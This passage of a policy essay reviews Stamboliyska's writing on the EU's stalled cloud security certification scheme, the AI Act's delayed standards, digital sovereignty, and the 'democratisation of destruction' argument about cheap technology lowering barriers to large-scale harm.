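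At the end of 2026, six years after the first draft of the EU's cloud security certification scheme (EUCS), a hospital still can't ask for an EUCS certificate. Stamboliyska's diagnosis has held up well, and the Commission's decision to separate security from sovereignty suggests that it came to a similar view. Her advice that companies work with certification bodies to meet the EUCS requirements has held up less well, because those requirements are still not settled.

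Companies are waiting for both EUCS and the AI Act's standards to set out technical requirements for good security, though Stamboliyska doesn't compare the two. Governments blocked EUCS over who should qualify, but no similar dispute explains the late AI standards. EUCS is also voluntary, so it can stay in draft for years without putting anyone in breach of the law, whereas the AI Act's duties will start in December 2027 with or without the standards.

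### Sovereignty and dangerous technology in the 2023 article

In the June 2024 article, Stamboliyska criticises the deadlock without saying which side was right about sovereignty. In her 2023 article for Annales des Mines, she observes that the EU and the United States denounce Chinese and Russian control of information while also trying to keep data on their own territory and strategic information out of foreign hands, though they are less concerned than China and Russia with shaping content. She also thinks the search for a common approach to "strategic autonomy" distinguishes the EU from the other three powers. She is less enthusiastic about digital sovereignty than its advocates usually are, but she doesn't reject the aim.

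In the same article, Stamboliyska makes an argument that bears more directly on AI. She begins with a saying she credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. She then draws on the idea of a "democratisation of destruction" from Timothy Shoup and August Leo Liljenberg of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. To do great harm with a tool, a person must understand what it can do, learn how it works, and become skilled at using it. Cheap, versatile technology makes all three steps easier, so small groups can do what once took a powerful state. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the new tools may be neither expensive nor obviously dangerous.

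She does not apply the three barriers to ChatGPT or propose any rule for AI. The argument would still support the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk, and it is a stronger reason for regulating AI than anything in her 2024 passage on the Act. The Commission has since moved closer to this concern. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes an EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI that responds to the growing cyber risks from advanced models and calls for safer models, stronger enforcement of existing rules and faster detection of vulnerabilities.
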